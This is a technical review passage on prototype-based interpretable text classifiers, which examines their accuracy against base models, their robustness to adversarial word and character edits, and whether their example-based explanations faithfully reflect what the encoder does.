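The weights don't depend on the prototype. If an input resembles one prototype for its acting and another for its music, the same words appear in the darkest shade for both. A token's weight is also different from its contribution to a match. The dot product of a prototype with the weighted average is the sum, over tokens, of weight times the token's own dot product with the prototype. A token with weight 0.5 and a dot product of 0.1 adds 0.05, while a token with weight 0.2 and a dot product of 0.9 adds 0.18. The shading would favour the wrong one. (Proto-lm inverts a distance, which doesn't split into token contributions this neatly, but the same objection applies.)

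### Prototype-specific spans in ProtoLens

ProtoLens largely avoids the problem of context, because the encoder reads the chosen span separately. For each prototype, the model works as follows:

1. It divides the text into short runs of words, encodes each run, and computes its cosine similarity to the prototype.
2. A small network reads this list of similarities and proposes several bell curves over the text, each with a centre, a width and a weight.
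3. The curve with the largest weight sets the span, which extends one width to either side of the centre.
4. The encoder turns the span into a vector, and the model computes its similarity to the prototype. A logistic regression combines the similarities for all the prototypes into a prediction.

The words outside the span can still influence which span the network picks, but in this description they can't change the span's vector.

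An earlier version of the paper, *Advancing Interpretability in Text Classification through Prototype Learning* (Wei and Zhu, 2024), describes the third step differently. Its mask gives full weight to words near the centre, then falls gradually to zero. For example, with a width of 2 and a smoothing value of 4, words three, four and five positions from the centre would have weights of 75%, 50% and 25%. If the released model works this way, some words just outside the displayed span affect the span's vector.

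The printed formulas for the bell curves also use the centre inconsistently. It is a position in the text, from 0 up to the number of runs, but one term of the training loss treats it as the typical value of the similarities, which are at most 1. As printed, this term would pull the centres towards the beginning of the text. In one published example, the span "highly entertaining flick" comes from the end of a long review, so either the code differs from the printed formula or the rest of the loss outweighs this term.

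That example is convincing because the span matches a prototype whose training sentences include one about "a very entertaining film with lots of comedy". In another example, the span from a negative review is "ended up watching it the whole 2 hours". Out of context, this could as easily be a compliment, but the sentences that come with its prototype are from viewers who forced themselves to sit through a film, one of whom gave up halfway.

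Encoding spans separately makes the explanation more complete but removes context that the classifier may need. In "I would not call it a good movie to see", the last five words alone reverse the meaning. Wei and Zhu found that five-word spans gave the highest accuracy on all five datasets in the earlier version, and they attribute the lower accuracy of one-word and three-word spans to missing context.

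ProtoLens also takes a middle course on where to put the prototypes. During training, it clusters all the training sentences and keeps the 50 nearest to each cluster's centre as candidates. Each prototype then takes a limited step towards the average of its three nearest candidates, or moves all the way there if it is already close. The reader sees those three sentences. If every pair of them has a similarity of 0.5, each has a similarity of about 0.82 to their average. They are therefore closer to the prototype than one text from a large, diffuse group would be, but they still don't match it exactly.

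Unlike projection in Proto-Trex, this alignment seems to improve accuracy. Wei and Zhu report that accuracy is 0.8 points (on Steam game reviews) to 1.9 points (on Yelp) lower without it. Their table doesn't show the spread between runs, so the smaller differences may be noise. The contrast with Proto-Trex is still plausible, because here the other parts of the model train alongside the moving prototypes, and a prototype never has to match a single text exactly.

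### Units for several labels in ProtoSiTex

ProtoSiTex splits "The view was breathtaking, but the staff was rude" into two units at the comma, encodes each unit, and links it to the prototype with the highest cosine similarity. Each unit takes on the label scores of its prototype. The model adds these scores over the units of a sentence and then over the sentences of a document, and caps each total at 1.

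An attention layer computes a new vector for each prototype by mixing the vectors of the document's units, and a feed-forward network turns that vector into label scores. The label scores therefore do not come from the displayed comparison, and the score for "the staff was rude" can depend on what the document says about the breathtaking view. The attention layer brings back context that encoding the units separately had kept out. Nareti and colleagues call the model "semi-interpretable" for reasons like this. They also found that attention, though less transparent, gave more accurate results than plain cosine similarity or Euclidean distance.

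The cap is meant to work like a logical "or", so that a document has a label if any of its units has it. But fractional scores can also add up across units. A score of 0.12 in each of nine sentences (about the average length of the paper's hotel reviews) sums to more than 1, which counts as certainty even though no single sentence provides much evidence. Training can teach the model to keep irrelevant scores very low, but the explanation links one unit to one prototype at a time, so it wouldn't reveal that a label came from many weak scores.

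Splitting text at punctuation can leave two topics in one unit. In one published error, the model predicts only the room label for the review "Spacious room with balcony with amazing view of the valley and the falls", which should also be labeled for location. Nareti and colleagues attribute the error to overlap between prototypes. A simpler explanation is that the review contains no comma, so it forms a single unit and takes all its labels from one prototype.

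For the display, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, writes a short summary of the common theme in the training units most similar to each prototype. The summary is easy to read but is not used in the prediction. It describes texts near the prototype rather than the vector itself, and a fluent summary can make a mixed group of texts look uniform.

### Searching for the important words afterwards

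*This Reads Like That* keeps the comparison simple and puts the effort into the explanation. The model compares the embedding of the whole sentence with projected prototypes. After the prediction, a separate procedure finds the words in the input that account for its similarity to the most influential prototypes:

1. It removes each remaining token in turn, encodes the shortened sentence again, and records how far the similarity falls.
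2. It permanently removes the token with the largest effect and repeats the first step, until ten tokens are gone.
3. It highlights the smallest set of removed tokens that accounts for at least 75% of the total fall.

The same search on the prototype's text finds the words that matter for a given input, so the highlighted words in a prototype can change from one input to the next.

The procedure reruns the encoder after every removal, so it measures a word's entire effect, including its influence on the vectors of other words. In the example of the lovely and the cold food, it would detect the effect of deleting "lovely" even if the match occurred at the position of "food". However, the search requires many passes through the encoder. A sentence of 20 tokens takes 20 + 19 + … + 11 = 155 passes, and each prototype's text takes more.

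The 75% is a share of the drop in similarity after ten tokens are removed, not of the similarity itself. If the similarity only drops from 0.90 to 0.80, the highlighted words explain 75% of that 0.10, and most of the similarity remains unexplained. The paper states its assumption that removing ten tokens erases the similarity between any two sentences. This is more plausible for a single sentence than for a long review.

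On film reviews, deleting the highlighted words lowered the probability of the predicted class by an average of 52.90 percentage points, compared with 19.12 for an older model that selects words before classifying. When only the highlighted words were kept, the probability fell by 2.63 points, compared with 5.81 for the older model. The first result is partly expected, because the search picks the words whose deletion has the largest effect. The second is better evidence, because the search never tests how well the selected words work alone. In these short texts, the highlighted words seem to include nearly everything that mattered to the prediction.

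## Accuracy and robustness compared with the base model

When researchers fine-tune the encoder, a prototype head scores within about one percentage point of the base model in most published comparisons. Some differences are larger. The biggest gains appear in studies whose base models score suspiciously low, and the biggest losses come from projecting prototypes onto training texts.

### Propaganda sentences

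Das and colleagues evaluated ProtoTEx using 21,230 news-article sentences, 35.2% of which contain propaganda. They kept a fifth of the sentences, about 4,250, for testing.

| Model | F1 on propaganda | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| BERT-large, linear head | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| BART-large, linear head | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| BART-large, nearest neighbours | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Simple version, no negative prototype | 0.40 | 0.62 |
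| ProtoTEx without normalisation | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| ProtoTEx with normalisation | 0.64 | 0.75 |

The full ProtoTEx model matches BART-large on macro F1 and trails it by 0.01 on propaganda. The test set has roughly 1,500 propaganda sentences, so sampling error alone would shift that score by about 0.01, and the results on this test set show no clear difference between the two models. Das and colleagues do not report how much scores vary across training runs. They report a significance test for BART-large against BERT-large but none for ProtoTEx against BART-large.

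Not every prototype model matched the base model. On the same task, the simple version scored 0.13 lower in macro F1. This average understates how poorly it did on propaganda, where its score was close to random guessing, because it still scored 0.83 on sentences without propaganda.

The nearest-neighbour classifier labels a sentence by the labels of the closest training sentences, which makes it the most literal form of case-based reasoning in the table. It trails the linear head by 0.08. Das and colleagues say that it used the BART-large encoder, but not whether the encoder was fine-tuned. If it was, closeness to labelled examples is a worse guide than a trained head. If it was not, the gap mostly measures what fine-tuning adds.

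### Seven tasks and five encoders

Xie and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They tested proto-lm on seven tasks with two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa, and on four of those tasks with BART-large, for a total of 32 comparisons.

| Task | What the model decides | Encoders | proto-lm minus base model, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Whether a film-review sentence is positive | 5 | +0.1 to +0.4 |
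| SST-5 | The same, on a scale of five grades | 4 | +0.1 to +0.4 |
| IMDb | Whether a whole film review is positive | 4 | +0.2 to +1.6 |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence answers a question | 5 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| MNLI | Whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or neither | 5 | −0.9 to −0.1 |
| WNLI | Whether a sentence implies a copy with its pronoun filled in | 4 | 0 to +1.5 |
| RTE | Whether one text implies another | 5 | +1.7 to +6.1 |

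Proto-lm scored higher in 20 comparisons, equal in three and lower in nine. All nine lower scores were on QNLI and MNLI, the two tasks with the most training data, and it scored lower on MNLI with every encoder. The drops are small but too consistent to fit Xie and colleagues' claim that there is no trade-off.

RTE shows the opposite pattern, with gains for all five encoders. RTE has only about 2,500 training examples, compared with almost 400,000 for MNLI, and the distance terms in the loss might keep the encoder from overfitting when data are scarce. This would be an advantage, but several features of the comparison make it uncertain.

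The baselines for most tasks were copied from the original papers on each encoder. The table marks only the WNLI baselines as coming from new experiments. Differences in training length, learning rate or software can therefore look like an effect of the prototypes.

The copied BERT scores may also come from different test data than the proto-lm scores. Devlin and colleagues' scores for BERT on these tasks, including 70.1% for BERT-large on RTE, came from a hidden test set. The WNLI scores in the proto-lm table look like counts out of 71, the number of examples in the public development set, since 34 out of 71 is 47.9% and 40 out of 71 is 56.3%. If they are, the 1.5-point gain on WNLI is a single sentence pair. If Xie and colleagues also used the development set for RTE, the largest gain in their table, 6.1 points for BERT-large, compares scores on two different sets.

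The published standard deviations don't help settle this. Xie and colleagues report values of 0.01 to 0.06 over five runs, for scores printed in percent. The RTE development set has 277 examples, so one more correct answer changes accuracy by 0.36 points, and a standard deviation of 0.02 points over five runs is impossible. If the standard deviations are fractions instead, 0.02 means two points, and most of the differences in the table are smaller than the variation between runs. In the appendix, the same method has standard deviations of 0.43 and 0.88 points on a set of cancer-research abstracts, which are more typical sizes.

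Finally, proto-lm's results use the best settings found for each task. Xie and colleagues tuned the number of prototypes, the value of $K$ and the loss weights on validation data. If the reported scores come from the same data, the tuning will have picked settings that happened to do well on those examples.

The appendix results are less favourable. On the cancer abstracts, Xie and colleagues tested proto-lm with two biomedical encoders, PubMedBERT and BioGPT. With PubMedBERT, it had an F1 of 83.15, compared with 82.32 for the base model. With BioGPT, it scored 82.78, compared with 85.12. That loss of 2.34 points is more than five times the standard deviation of proto-lm's runs. They also replaced the classifier with a regression that predicts how similar two biomedical sentences are. Its squared error was 16% higher than the base model's with PubMedBERT and 7% higher with BioGPT. They call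 these results competitive and again conclude that interpretability doesn't reduce performance, but proto-lm did worse than the base model in three of the four comparisons.

### Attention heads and ten classes

Wen and colleagues compared GAProtoNet with their own runs of the base models, which used an ordinary head with two hidden layers. These base models are strong, with RoBERTa-large reaching 96.38% on IMDb, above the 95.6% that Xie and colleagues list for the same encoder. The table shows accuracy, averaged over five runs, for the base model and then for GAProtoNet with four attention heads.

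| Dataset | Classes | DistilBERT | XLNet | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | 2 | 97.49 → 97.94 | 98.73 → 99.08 | 98.97 → 99.09 |
| IMDb | 2 | 92.91 → 92.79 | 95.79 → 95.96 | 96.38 → 96.53 |
| Yelp | 2 | 97.25 → 97.40 | 98.12 → 98.19 | 98.18 → 98.27 |
| Tweets | 4 | 76.84 → 75.43 | 79.52 → 80.64 | 81.63 → 81.84 |
| Yahoo questions | 10 | 71.17 → 71.40 | 75.80 → 74.12 | 75.46 → 73.79 |

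GAProtoNet is ahead in 11 of the 15 comparisons, but its losses are larger than most of its gains. The average difference is −0.1 points. On the three binary datasets, no difference exceeds half a point.

Wen and colleagues don't report the spread between runs, and some of their numbers are inconsistent. Yelp has two balanced classes, so recall and F1 determine accuracy. XLNet's recall of 98.25 and F1 of 98.40 imply an accuracy of about 98.4%, not the reported 98.12%. This discrepancy is four times GAProtoNet's gain over XLNet on that dataset, so gains of a tenth of a point mean very little here.

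The version with one attention head was less accurate than the base model in 13 of 15 comparisons. On Yahoo with RoBERTa-large, its accuracy was 3.2 points lower, and using four heads reduced the gap to 1.7 points. This would make sense if the bottleneck matters more with many classes, because four heads pass on four times as many numbers as one. Wen and colleagues call the ten-class result comparable to the black-box models, which is generous given a loss of 1.7 points with both stronger encoders.

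The accuracy of Wen and colleagues' model peaked at 20 prototypes on three datasets and fell as the number rose to 40, while the share of prototypes with a distinct nearest text also fell. They infer that duplicate prototypes hurt accuracy. In proto-lm, accuracy was higher with more prototypes, although a smaller share of them were unique. The two models differ in too many ways to infer from either result how many prototypes a new design should have. If Wen and colleagues chose 20 by looking at test accuracy, that choice also slightly inflates their main results.

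In Wen and colleagues' table, the "Improvement" row shows gains of 3 to 7% for GAProtoNet over the best earlier prototype network in each column, often ProtoTEx, not over the base models. ProtoTEx is 3.1 to 6.4 points less accurate than RoBERTa-large in their results, but only 0.5 to 4.2 points below DistilBERT. They don't state which encoder their version of ProtoTEx used, so some of the gap may come from the encoder rather than the prototypes. The datasets also lack a class like "no propaganda", which ProtoTEx's negative prototype was meant for.

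### Weak base models

Proto-Trex has some of the largest gains and losses in this literature. Friedrich and colleagues compared it with five encoders, each with an ordinary head of two non-linear layers. The figures are balanced accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs, first for the base model and then for Proto-Trex.

| Encoder | Compared with prototypes | Yelp | Movie | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
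| Sentence-BERT | Whole text | 94.92 → 93.59 | 84.56 → 80.05 | 84.40 → 73.19 |
| CLIP | Whole text | 93.78 → 87.16 | 75.49 → 63.52 | 80.82 → 67.75 |
| BERT | Groups of words | 89.41 → 92.10 | 61.45 → 75.51 | 76.88 → 79.35 |
| GPT-2 | Groups of words | 93.78 → 95.32 | 87.05 → 84.57 | 81.56 → 84.14 |
| DistilBERT | Groups of words | 92.91 → 92.71 | 79.62 → 78.64 | 81.57 → 83.39 |

The first two encoders score lower than the base model on all three datasets, mostly because of projection. Before projection, they were within two points of the base model on each dataset.

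The 14-point gain for BERT on film reviews is the most striking number in the table, but it is not very informative because the base model scored only 61.45% on a two-class task, 11 points better than guessing. The smaller DistilBERT reached 79.62% with the same kind of head. In the comparison by Xie and colleagues, BERT-large scores 94.9% on SST-2, which also consists of short sentences from film reviews.

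The likely cause is the frozen encoder, since BERT's classification token summarises a sentence poorly until the encoder is trained on a task. If the base model read only that token while Proto-Trex compared its prototypes with all the word vectors, the prototype model had much better input. The head's architecture can't be the problem, because a head with two non-linear layers can represent any boundary that a linear one can. A fairer control would give the ordinary head the average of all the word vectors.

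GPT-2 is a better test because its base model is the strongest of the five on film reviews. Proto-Trex lost 2.48 points on film reviews but gained 1.54 on Yelp and 2.58 on toxic comments. These differences are several times the reported confidence intervals, so they are probably real for these datasets.

The data are also easier than the full datasets. Friedrich and colleagues removed every text longer than 40 tokens, partly because CLIP accepts only short inputs. Yelp reviews often run to several paragraphs, so the filter keeps only the shortest. Long reviews are more likely to mix praise and complaints, and mixed reviews would be the hardest to classify by comparison with a few short examples.

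User edits to the prototypes changed accuracy by −0.07 to +0.37 points across two encoders and three datasets. This is weak support for Friedrich and colleagues' suggestion that users may improve performance this way.

ProtoLens has a similar problem with its base model. In the first version of their paper, Wei and Zhu compared it with the encoder MPNet and with a bag-of-words model, which uses the words in a text but ignores their order:

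| Model | IMDb | Amazon | Yelp | Hotel | Steam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.877 | 0.830 | 0.908 | 0.905 | 0.844 |
| MPNet | 0.846 | 0.899 | 0.950 | 0.961 | 0.913 |
| ProtoLens | 0.903 | 0.937 | 0.962 | 0.963 | 0.931 |

ProtoLens beats MPNet on all five datasets, by 0.2 points on hotel reviews and 5.7 on IMDb. But on IMDb, MPNet does worse than the bag of words, which a fine-tuned transformer shouldn't. Xie and colleagues report 91.3% on IMDb for the smallest BERT, and Wen and colleagues report 92.91% for DistilBERT, both higher than ProtoLens's 90.3%. The MPNet baseline may have had a frozen encoder or may have read only the beginning of each review. Until someone compares ProtoLens with a well-tuned version of its own encoder, its gain on IMDb is stronger evidence of a weak baseline than of a benefit from the prototypes.

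The accuracy gap between baselines in different papers is generally larger than the gap between a prototype model and its baseline in the same paper. DistilBERT with an ordinary head scores 92.91% on Yelp in one study and 97.25% in another. The studies chose different reviews and trained differently, so neither figure is an error. A prototype model's accuracy in one paper therefore can't be compared with a base model's accuracy in another.

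### What equal accuracy shows

Because many prototype heads are linear or nearly so, they should match the ordinary head whenever fine-tuning has already separated the classes. Training can still fail, as it did with the simple version of ProtoTEx.

Equal accuracy therefore suggests that users can usually add a prototype head to a fine-tuned encoder without losing much accuracy. It doesn't show that the prototypes represent anything, because a head with fixed random prototypes could also match the base model, and proto-lm may be close to such a head.

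None of these papers reports a control that fixes the prototypes at random values and trains everything else as usual. If accuracy stayed the same, learning the prototypes would have contributed nothing to it, and the case for learned prototypes would have to rest on the explanations alone.

The choice of datasets also limits the comparisons. Many of the experiments classify reviews as positive or negative, and on Yelp and the hotel reviews, Wei and Zhu's bag-of-words model is already about 91% accurate. The strongest base models reach 98% or 99%, which leaves almost no room for differences between classification heads to show. The results on ten classes, with BioGPT and on MNLI are more useful for this reason, and each set includes modest losses for the prototype model, between 0.1 and 3.2 points. It would be useful to test whether these losses grow with 50 or 100 classes. The encoders date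 from 2018 to 2022.

### Attacks on the input text

A classifier can be accurate on ordinary text and still change its prediction when someone alters a few letters. Sourati and colleagues studied whether prototype models are more robust to such edits than their base models. Earlier work had found this advantage in image models, and they were the first to test it systematically for text.

They used BERT, the encoder of BART, and Electra (another pretrained encoder), each with an ordinary head and with a prototype head. The main datasets were IMDb (two classes), AG News (four classes) and DBPedia (Wikipedia articles in nine classes). Five attack programs altered the texts, some by replacing words with synonyms and others by inserting, deleting or swapping characters, so that "embarrassingly foolish" becomes "embarrassing 1 y fo 0 lish". Such programs look for the words that matter most to the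 prediction and alter them until the label changes.

Sourati and colleagues ran the attacks in two ways:

- In the targeted setting, the program attacks the model under test directly and can query it as often as it likes. The measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.
- In the static setting, the program attacks three other models (BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT with ordinary heads). Sourati and colleagues kept only the original texts whose altered versions fooled all three, then measured the accuracy of the model under test on those versions. For one attack on DBPedia, 347 texts survived this filter, which gives 1,041 altered versions. (The paper prints 1401, apparently with two digits swapped.)

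The static setting also includes a third kind of model, an ordinary classifier trained with altered texts added to its data (adversarial training). The table shows results averaged over the three encoders and five attacks.

| Dataset | Attack success, base model | Attack success, prototypes | Static accuracy, base model | Static accuracy, prototypes | Static accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
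| AG News | 59.2% | 38.8% | 69.7% | 76.1% | 73.0% |
| DBPedia | 37.2% | 20.7% | 71.9% | 75.5% | 84.9% |
| IMDb | 82.4% | 53.7% | 85.5% | 87.2% | 90.2% |

The prototype model did better than the base model under targeted attack in all 45 combinations of encoder, dataset and attack. For example, the synonym attack TextFooler succeeded against 99.9% of the base BERT's correct predictions on IMDb and 79.8% of the prototype model's. That is a large improvement for a change to the last layer, but the prototype model is still far from robust.

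The static gains are smaller, between 1.7 and 6.4 points on average. Adversarial training helped more than prototypes in 32 of 45 combinations. The exception is AG News, where it slightly lowered Electra's accuracy on altered texts while the prototype head raised it by 12 points. Adversarial training has an advantage in this test because its extra training data come from the same collection of attacks. Sourati and colleagues reasonably argue that prototypes are still attractive because they need no additional data.

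The fourth static test used altered film-review sentences from AdvGLUE that people had checked. The base models scored 29.8%, 42.0% and 44.3%, and the prototype models scored 50.4%, 51.1% and 65.6%. Guessing between the two classes would get about 50%, so two of the three prototype models only reached about chance.

### The best of 270 settings

These comparisons favour the prototype models, because the table reports only the best of many settings for them, while the base models had no comparable range of settings. Sourati and colleagues trained prototype models with two distance functions, five numbers of prototypes and three values for each of three loss weights, which makes 270 settings for each encoder and dataset. The table reports the setting with the lowest attack success rate or the highest accuracy on the altered texts.

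Even if all 270 settings were equally good and differed only by chance, the best one would score almost three standard deviations above the average. Sourati and colleagues also report averages over all the settings, and in the static tests these reverse the main result. The prototype models beat the base models in 45 of 48 static comparisons with the best settings, but in only 15 when scores are averaged over all settings.

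The targeted results depended less on the settings. Sourati and colleagues report that attacks still succeeded less often against the prototype models when results were averaged over all settings. But another measure, the share of words an attack has to change, followed the same pattern as the static tests. On that measure, the prototype models did better in 71% of cases with the best settings and in 31% with the average.

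A prototype model with well-chosen settings can be more robust than its base model, but one with merely reasonable settings may well be less robust to attacks carried over from other models. Choosing the settings well requires altered texts, which a user could instead use for adversarial training. The finding that some prototype model beat GPT-4o and Llama 3 in every static test is also weaker because it relies on selecting the best models. Those two general-purpose language models from 2024 had not been fine-tuned for the tasks, and each was compared with the best of several hundred classifiers.

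### Clustering, prototype numbers and the cause of the gains

Two settings made a clear difference. The first is the weight of the clustering loss, which pulls every training text towards its nearest prototype. Attacks succeeded more often when Sourati and colleagues raised it to 10, the highest value they tried. They suggest that tight clustering makes the embeddings less varied. If so, the aim of readable prototypes would conflict with robustness.

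Their evidence doesn't fit this account. They report that the distances between texts and prototypes, after a transformation, had a standard deviation of $1.7 \times 10^{-7}$ with a weight of 0.9 and $1.5 \times 10^{-6}$ with a weight of 10. They describe the distances as smaller under stronger clustering, but the second number is almost nine times the first. The effect on robustness may be real even if this explanation is wrong.

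The second setting is the number of prototypes. Two were too few, but the attack success rate was roughly stable between four and 64. Sourati and colleagues attribute the weaker result with two prototypes to the small number of patterns they can capture. With two prototypes, the head also receives only two numbers per text, which is little information for telling nine classes apart. The distance function, the encoder and the other two loss weights had no noticeable effect.

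The head with cosine similarity was as robust as the one with Euclidean distance, even though it separates classes with flat boundaries, as ordinary classifiers do. This casts doubt on the explanation given by Sourati and colleagues, who believe that flat boundaries make ordinary classifiers fragile and that prototype models avoid the problem by comparing a text with the centres of the classes. Prototypes probably help for another reason, perhaps because few numbers pass through the prototype layer or because the training loss has extra terms.

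Another possibility is that prototype heads make the attacker's search harder. Programs such as TextFooler measure how the model's confidence changes as they alter each word. If a prototype head's probabilities barely change until the label flips, the program has little to guide its search, even though there are altered texts that would fool the model. This would explain why the gains are much larger under targeted attack than in the static tests, which involve no search against the model. Comparing both heads after adjusting their confidence to the same scale would test this explanation.

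Sourati and colleagues also show how a successful attack appears in the explanation. The model correctly classifies a DBPedia entry on Saint Eigrad, a sixth-century saint from North Wales, as "Agent", the category that includes people. The training texts nearest to the two prototypes that most influence this prediction are also in that class. When TextFooler changes "saint" to "street", the model predicts "Place", and the two most influential prototypes both represent places. Sourati and colleagues checked that altered texts kept their meaning by comparing embeddings, which gave an average similarity of 0.97, but this example shows that the check can miss a change in meaning. From the new prototypes, the user can see that the encoder has moved the text into a region of places, but must compare the two inputs to find the word that moved it.

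## What the prototypes explain about the encoder

Prototype models usually come close to their base models in accuracy, so the case for using one rests on its explanations. The argument by Das and colleagues that these are "faithful by design" has three steps:

1. The class scores depend on a text only through its distances to the prototypes.
2. Each prototype stands for the training texts closest to it.
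3. Those training texts therefore explain the decision.

ProtoTEx, Proto-Trex and proto-lm are built to compute each class score as an exact sum of prototype terms. An ordinary linear head also computes each score as an exact sum, over the coordinates of the embedding, but people don't usually offer those terms as an explanation. Each term in a prototype head comes with texts a person can read, so any explanation has to come from those texts.

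The farther a text is from its prototype, the less well it represents it, and the distance can be large when a design leaves the prototype where training put it. In a figure caption, Das and colleagues describe the retrieved sentences as examples that "directly influenced" the decision. Those sentences did affect the encoder and the prototypes during training, as did about 15,000 others. But to make a prediction, ProtoTEx uses the prototype vectors, not the training sentences. If the training set were deleted after training, the predictions would be the same, but there would be no sentences to retrieve as explanations.

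The last step assumes that a reader can tell what the input and the training text have in common. Das and colleagues print an example in which the input mentions a "feeding frenzy" among internet sleuths, and one of the retrieved sentences calls an investigation a "witch hunt". The paper highlights both phrases, so a reader will probably conclude that the model responded to loaded language. But the caption acknowledges that the model did not produce the highlights. The model only retrieved the sentence, which, like the input, is about an American political scandal.

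Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues make the same point about image models in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021). People often justify a judgement by pointing to a similar case, but this helps only if the listener finds the two cases similar for the same reasons. If a network measures similarity on a different basis, a reader would have to interpret the encoder's vectors to understand the comparison.

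### Faithful to the head or to the model

The scores for a text $t$ are $g(f(t))$, where $f$ is the encoder and $g$ is the prototype head. An explanation is faithful to the head if it accurately describes how $g$ turns the vector $f(t)$ into scores. To be faithful to the whole model, it must also describe how $f$ turned the words into that vector. The sum over prototypes describes $g$ exactly but contains no information about $f$. In ProtoTEx, $g$ consists of 20 prototypes and 40 weights, while $f$ is the encoder of BART-large.

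Xie and colleagues acknowledge the difference in their limitations section, where they call proto-lm's interpretability "constrained by the interpretability of the foundational language model". This is a large concession, because that model is the black box they set out to make interpretable. Their abstract still presents proto-lm as a white-box framework. Nareti and colleagues also promise faithful explanations, though they use the label "semi-interpretable".

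Jacovi and Goldberg recommend testing models that are said to be inherently interpretable in the same way as post hoc explanations: "Inherent interpretability is a claim until proven otherwise." As a precedent, they cite attention weights, which some researchers had treated as a built-in explanation of a network's output until later experiments cast doubt on how faithful they were.

### Two encoders with the same explanation

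Suppose on a restaurant site, all short reviews are favourable and all long ones are complaints. Two encoders each turn a review into a single number. The sentiment encoder subtracts the number of unfavourable words from the number of favourable ones. The length encoder subtracts the number of words from 8 and halves the result. Both encoders feed the same kind of head, which has a positive prototype at 2 and a negative one at −2 and chooses the class of the nearer prototype.

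| Review | Words | Sentiment encoder | Length encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: "Lovely food, kind staff" | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Training: "We waited an hour for cold soup from a very rude waiter" | 12 | −2 | −2 |
| New: "Great soup, friendly waiter" | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| New: "We came back twice for the great soup and the friendly waiter" | 12 | 2 | −2 |
| New: "Cold soup, rude waiter" | 4 | −2 | 2 |

Both models give "Great soup, friendly waiter" a positive label with the same probability, and both explain the label with "Lovely food, kind staff". The explanation is faithful to the head in both cases. It also describes the sentiment model well, but it is misleading about the length model, which would have given any four words the same label.

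The two models label the last two reviews differently. The length model labels the long favourable review negative and shows the complaint about the rude waiter as its explanation. A reader would notice that something was wrong, so prototypes can expose this kind of problem on reviews where length and sentiment conflict. Where they agree, the two models produce identical vectors, scores and displayed texts.

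Under a common test described by Jacovi and Goldberg, an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same decisions. Prototype explanations fail this test because different prototypes can give the same classifier. The two encoders show the opposite failure, where models that work differently get the same explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn that counterexamples are easy to find for almost any method, so a single one is not very informative. It matters more how often such failures happen in trained models.

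### Evidence from image models

Hoffmann and colleagues built something close to the length encoder using ProtoPNet, the network that classifies 200 species of birds. They picked 100 species at random and compressed all of their training photographs as JPEGs at 20% quality. People barely notice the resulting artefacts, but in this training set the artefacts revealed whether a bird belonged to one of the 100 chosen species.

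Three networks with different encoders were 80% to 82% accurate when the test photographs had the same compression as the training photographs, but only 45% to 50% accurate on the original, uncompressed test photographs. The whole drop came from the species with compressed training photographs, because the test photographs of the other 100 species were the same in both tests. If the species with compressed training photographs make up about half of the test set, accuracy on them must have dropped by 63 to 72 percentage points.

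The networks had relied heavily on compression artefacts, but the explanations showed only parts of birds that looked like those in the test photographs. When Hoffmann and colleagues removed the artefacts, the similarity scores fell sharply and the ranking of the prototypes changed, even though the photographs looked almost the same to a person.

The correlation was artificial, but similar ones could arise when the images for different classes come from different sources. Hoffmann and colleagues partly fixed the problem by compressing each training image with a probability of 50%, whatever its species. Accuracy was then 75% to 77% on the compressed test set and 76% to 78% on the original one. The similarity scores became steadier but still changed somewhat with compression.

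In their other experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues added noise, too faint for people to see, to parts of a photograph until the network matched the prototype of a bird's head to the bird's stomach. The network still named the right species. With one encoder, the noise moved at least one of the five most similar prototypes to the wrong place in 99.5% of 200 photographs. Training on noisy images cut that figure to 34.0%, but also cut accuracy from 75.8% to 56.3%. The researchers find the effect of such noise unsurprising and consider the compression result more relevant in practice. They present their paper as a call for caution and don't dispute that prototypes are generally useful.

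In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) took ProtoViT, a vision transformer with a prototype layer, and projected its prototypes onto parts of car photographs instead of bird photographs. The model still identified bird species with 85% accuracy. Its explanations showed parts of cars, although the class scores were still exact sums over the prototypes.

Baniecki and Biecek also planted hidden triggers in PIP-Net models that classify skin lesions as benign or malignant. With a naive attack, one prototype highlighted the trigger, so a person could have spotted it. In more careful attacks, the trigger changed the prediction while the explanation stayed the same or highlighted something other than the trigger. These attacks require influence over the training process or data, so they are weak evidence about ordinary errors. But they show that an explanation can mislead even when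 the prediction is a sum over prototypes.

### How much of this applies to text

Most of the evidence is about images. In *This looks like what?*, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 papers on models that use prototypes for parts of an input, of which 42 were about images and two about text. Their list of venues leaves out the ACL conference, where ProtoLens appeared, so the count for text is probably too low. They conclude that matching an image to a prototype doesn't show whether the model relied on shape, colour or texture. The equivalent question for text is whether the model relied on topic, sentiment, style or length.

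The compression experiment seems to apply most directly. A text dataset can easily contain cues that correlate with the labels but that a reader wouldn't consider reasons, such as length, punctuation or a recurring name. Unlike compression artefacts, these cues are visible in the displayed texts. A reader could notice that all the favourable examples are short, but would probably pay attention to what they say about the food. Highlighted words don't rule out such cues, because a word's vector can also carry information from the rest of the text.

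Invisible noise has no exact equivalent in text, since any edit changes at least one character. The closest equivalent is an attack that swaps letters or synonyms, which readers can see even if they can't tell why it matters. Moving a match from head to stomach also requires a model that compares parts of an input, so the experiment is relevant to designs that compare word groups or spans but not to those that compare whole texts.

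The car experiment would be even easier to run on text designs that don't project their prototypes. The texts they display play no part in their predictions, so the nearest texts could come from a different collection. A classifier of restaurant reviews would then explain its labels with car reviews, and its accuracy would stay the same. In sentence-level Proto-Trex, which does project its prototypes, accuracy would depend on how well ten car reviews could replace ten restaurant reviews. The papers on text designs don't report such an experiment.

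According to *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (2023), sentence transformers such as Sentence-BERT learn to predict a similarity judgement between two texts. Their distances may therefore agree with human judgements better than those of an image network that has only learned to name objects. But even when the encoder's similarity score for two reviews matches a person's, it may depend on different features of the text. Fine-tuning on class labels may also weaken the agreement, because it trains the encoder to group texts by label.

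### Removing prototypes

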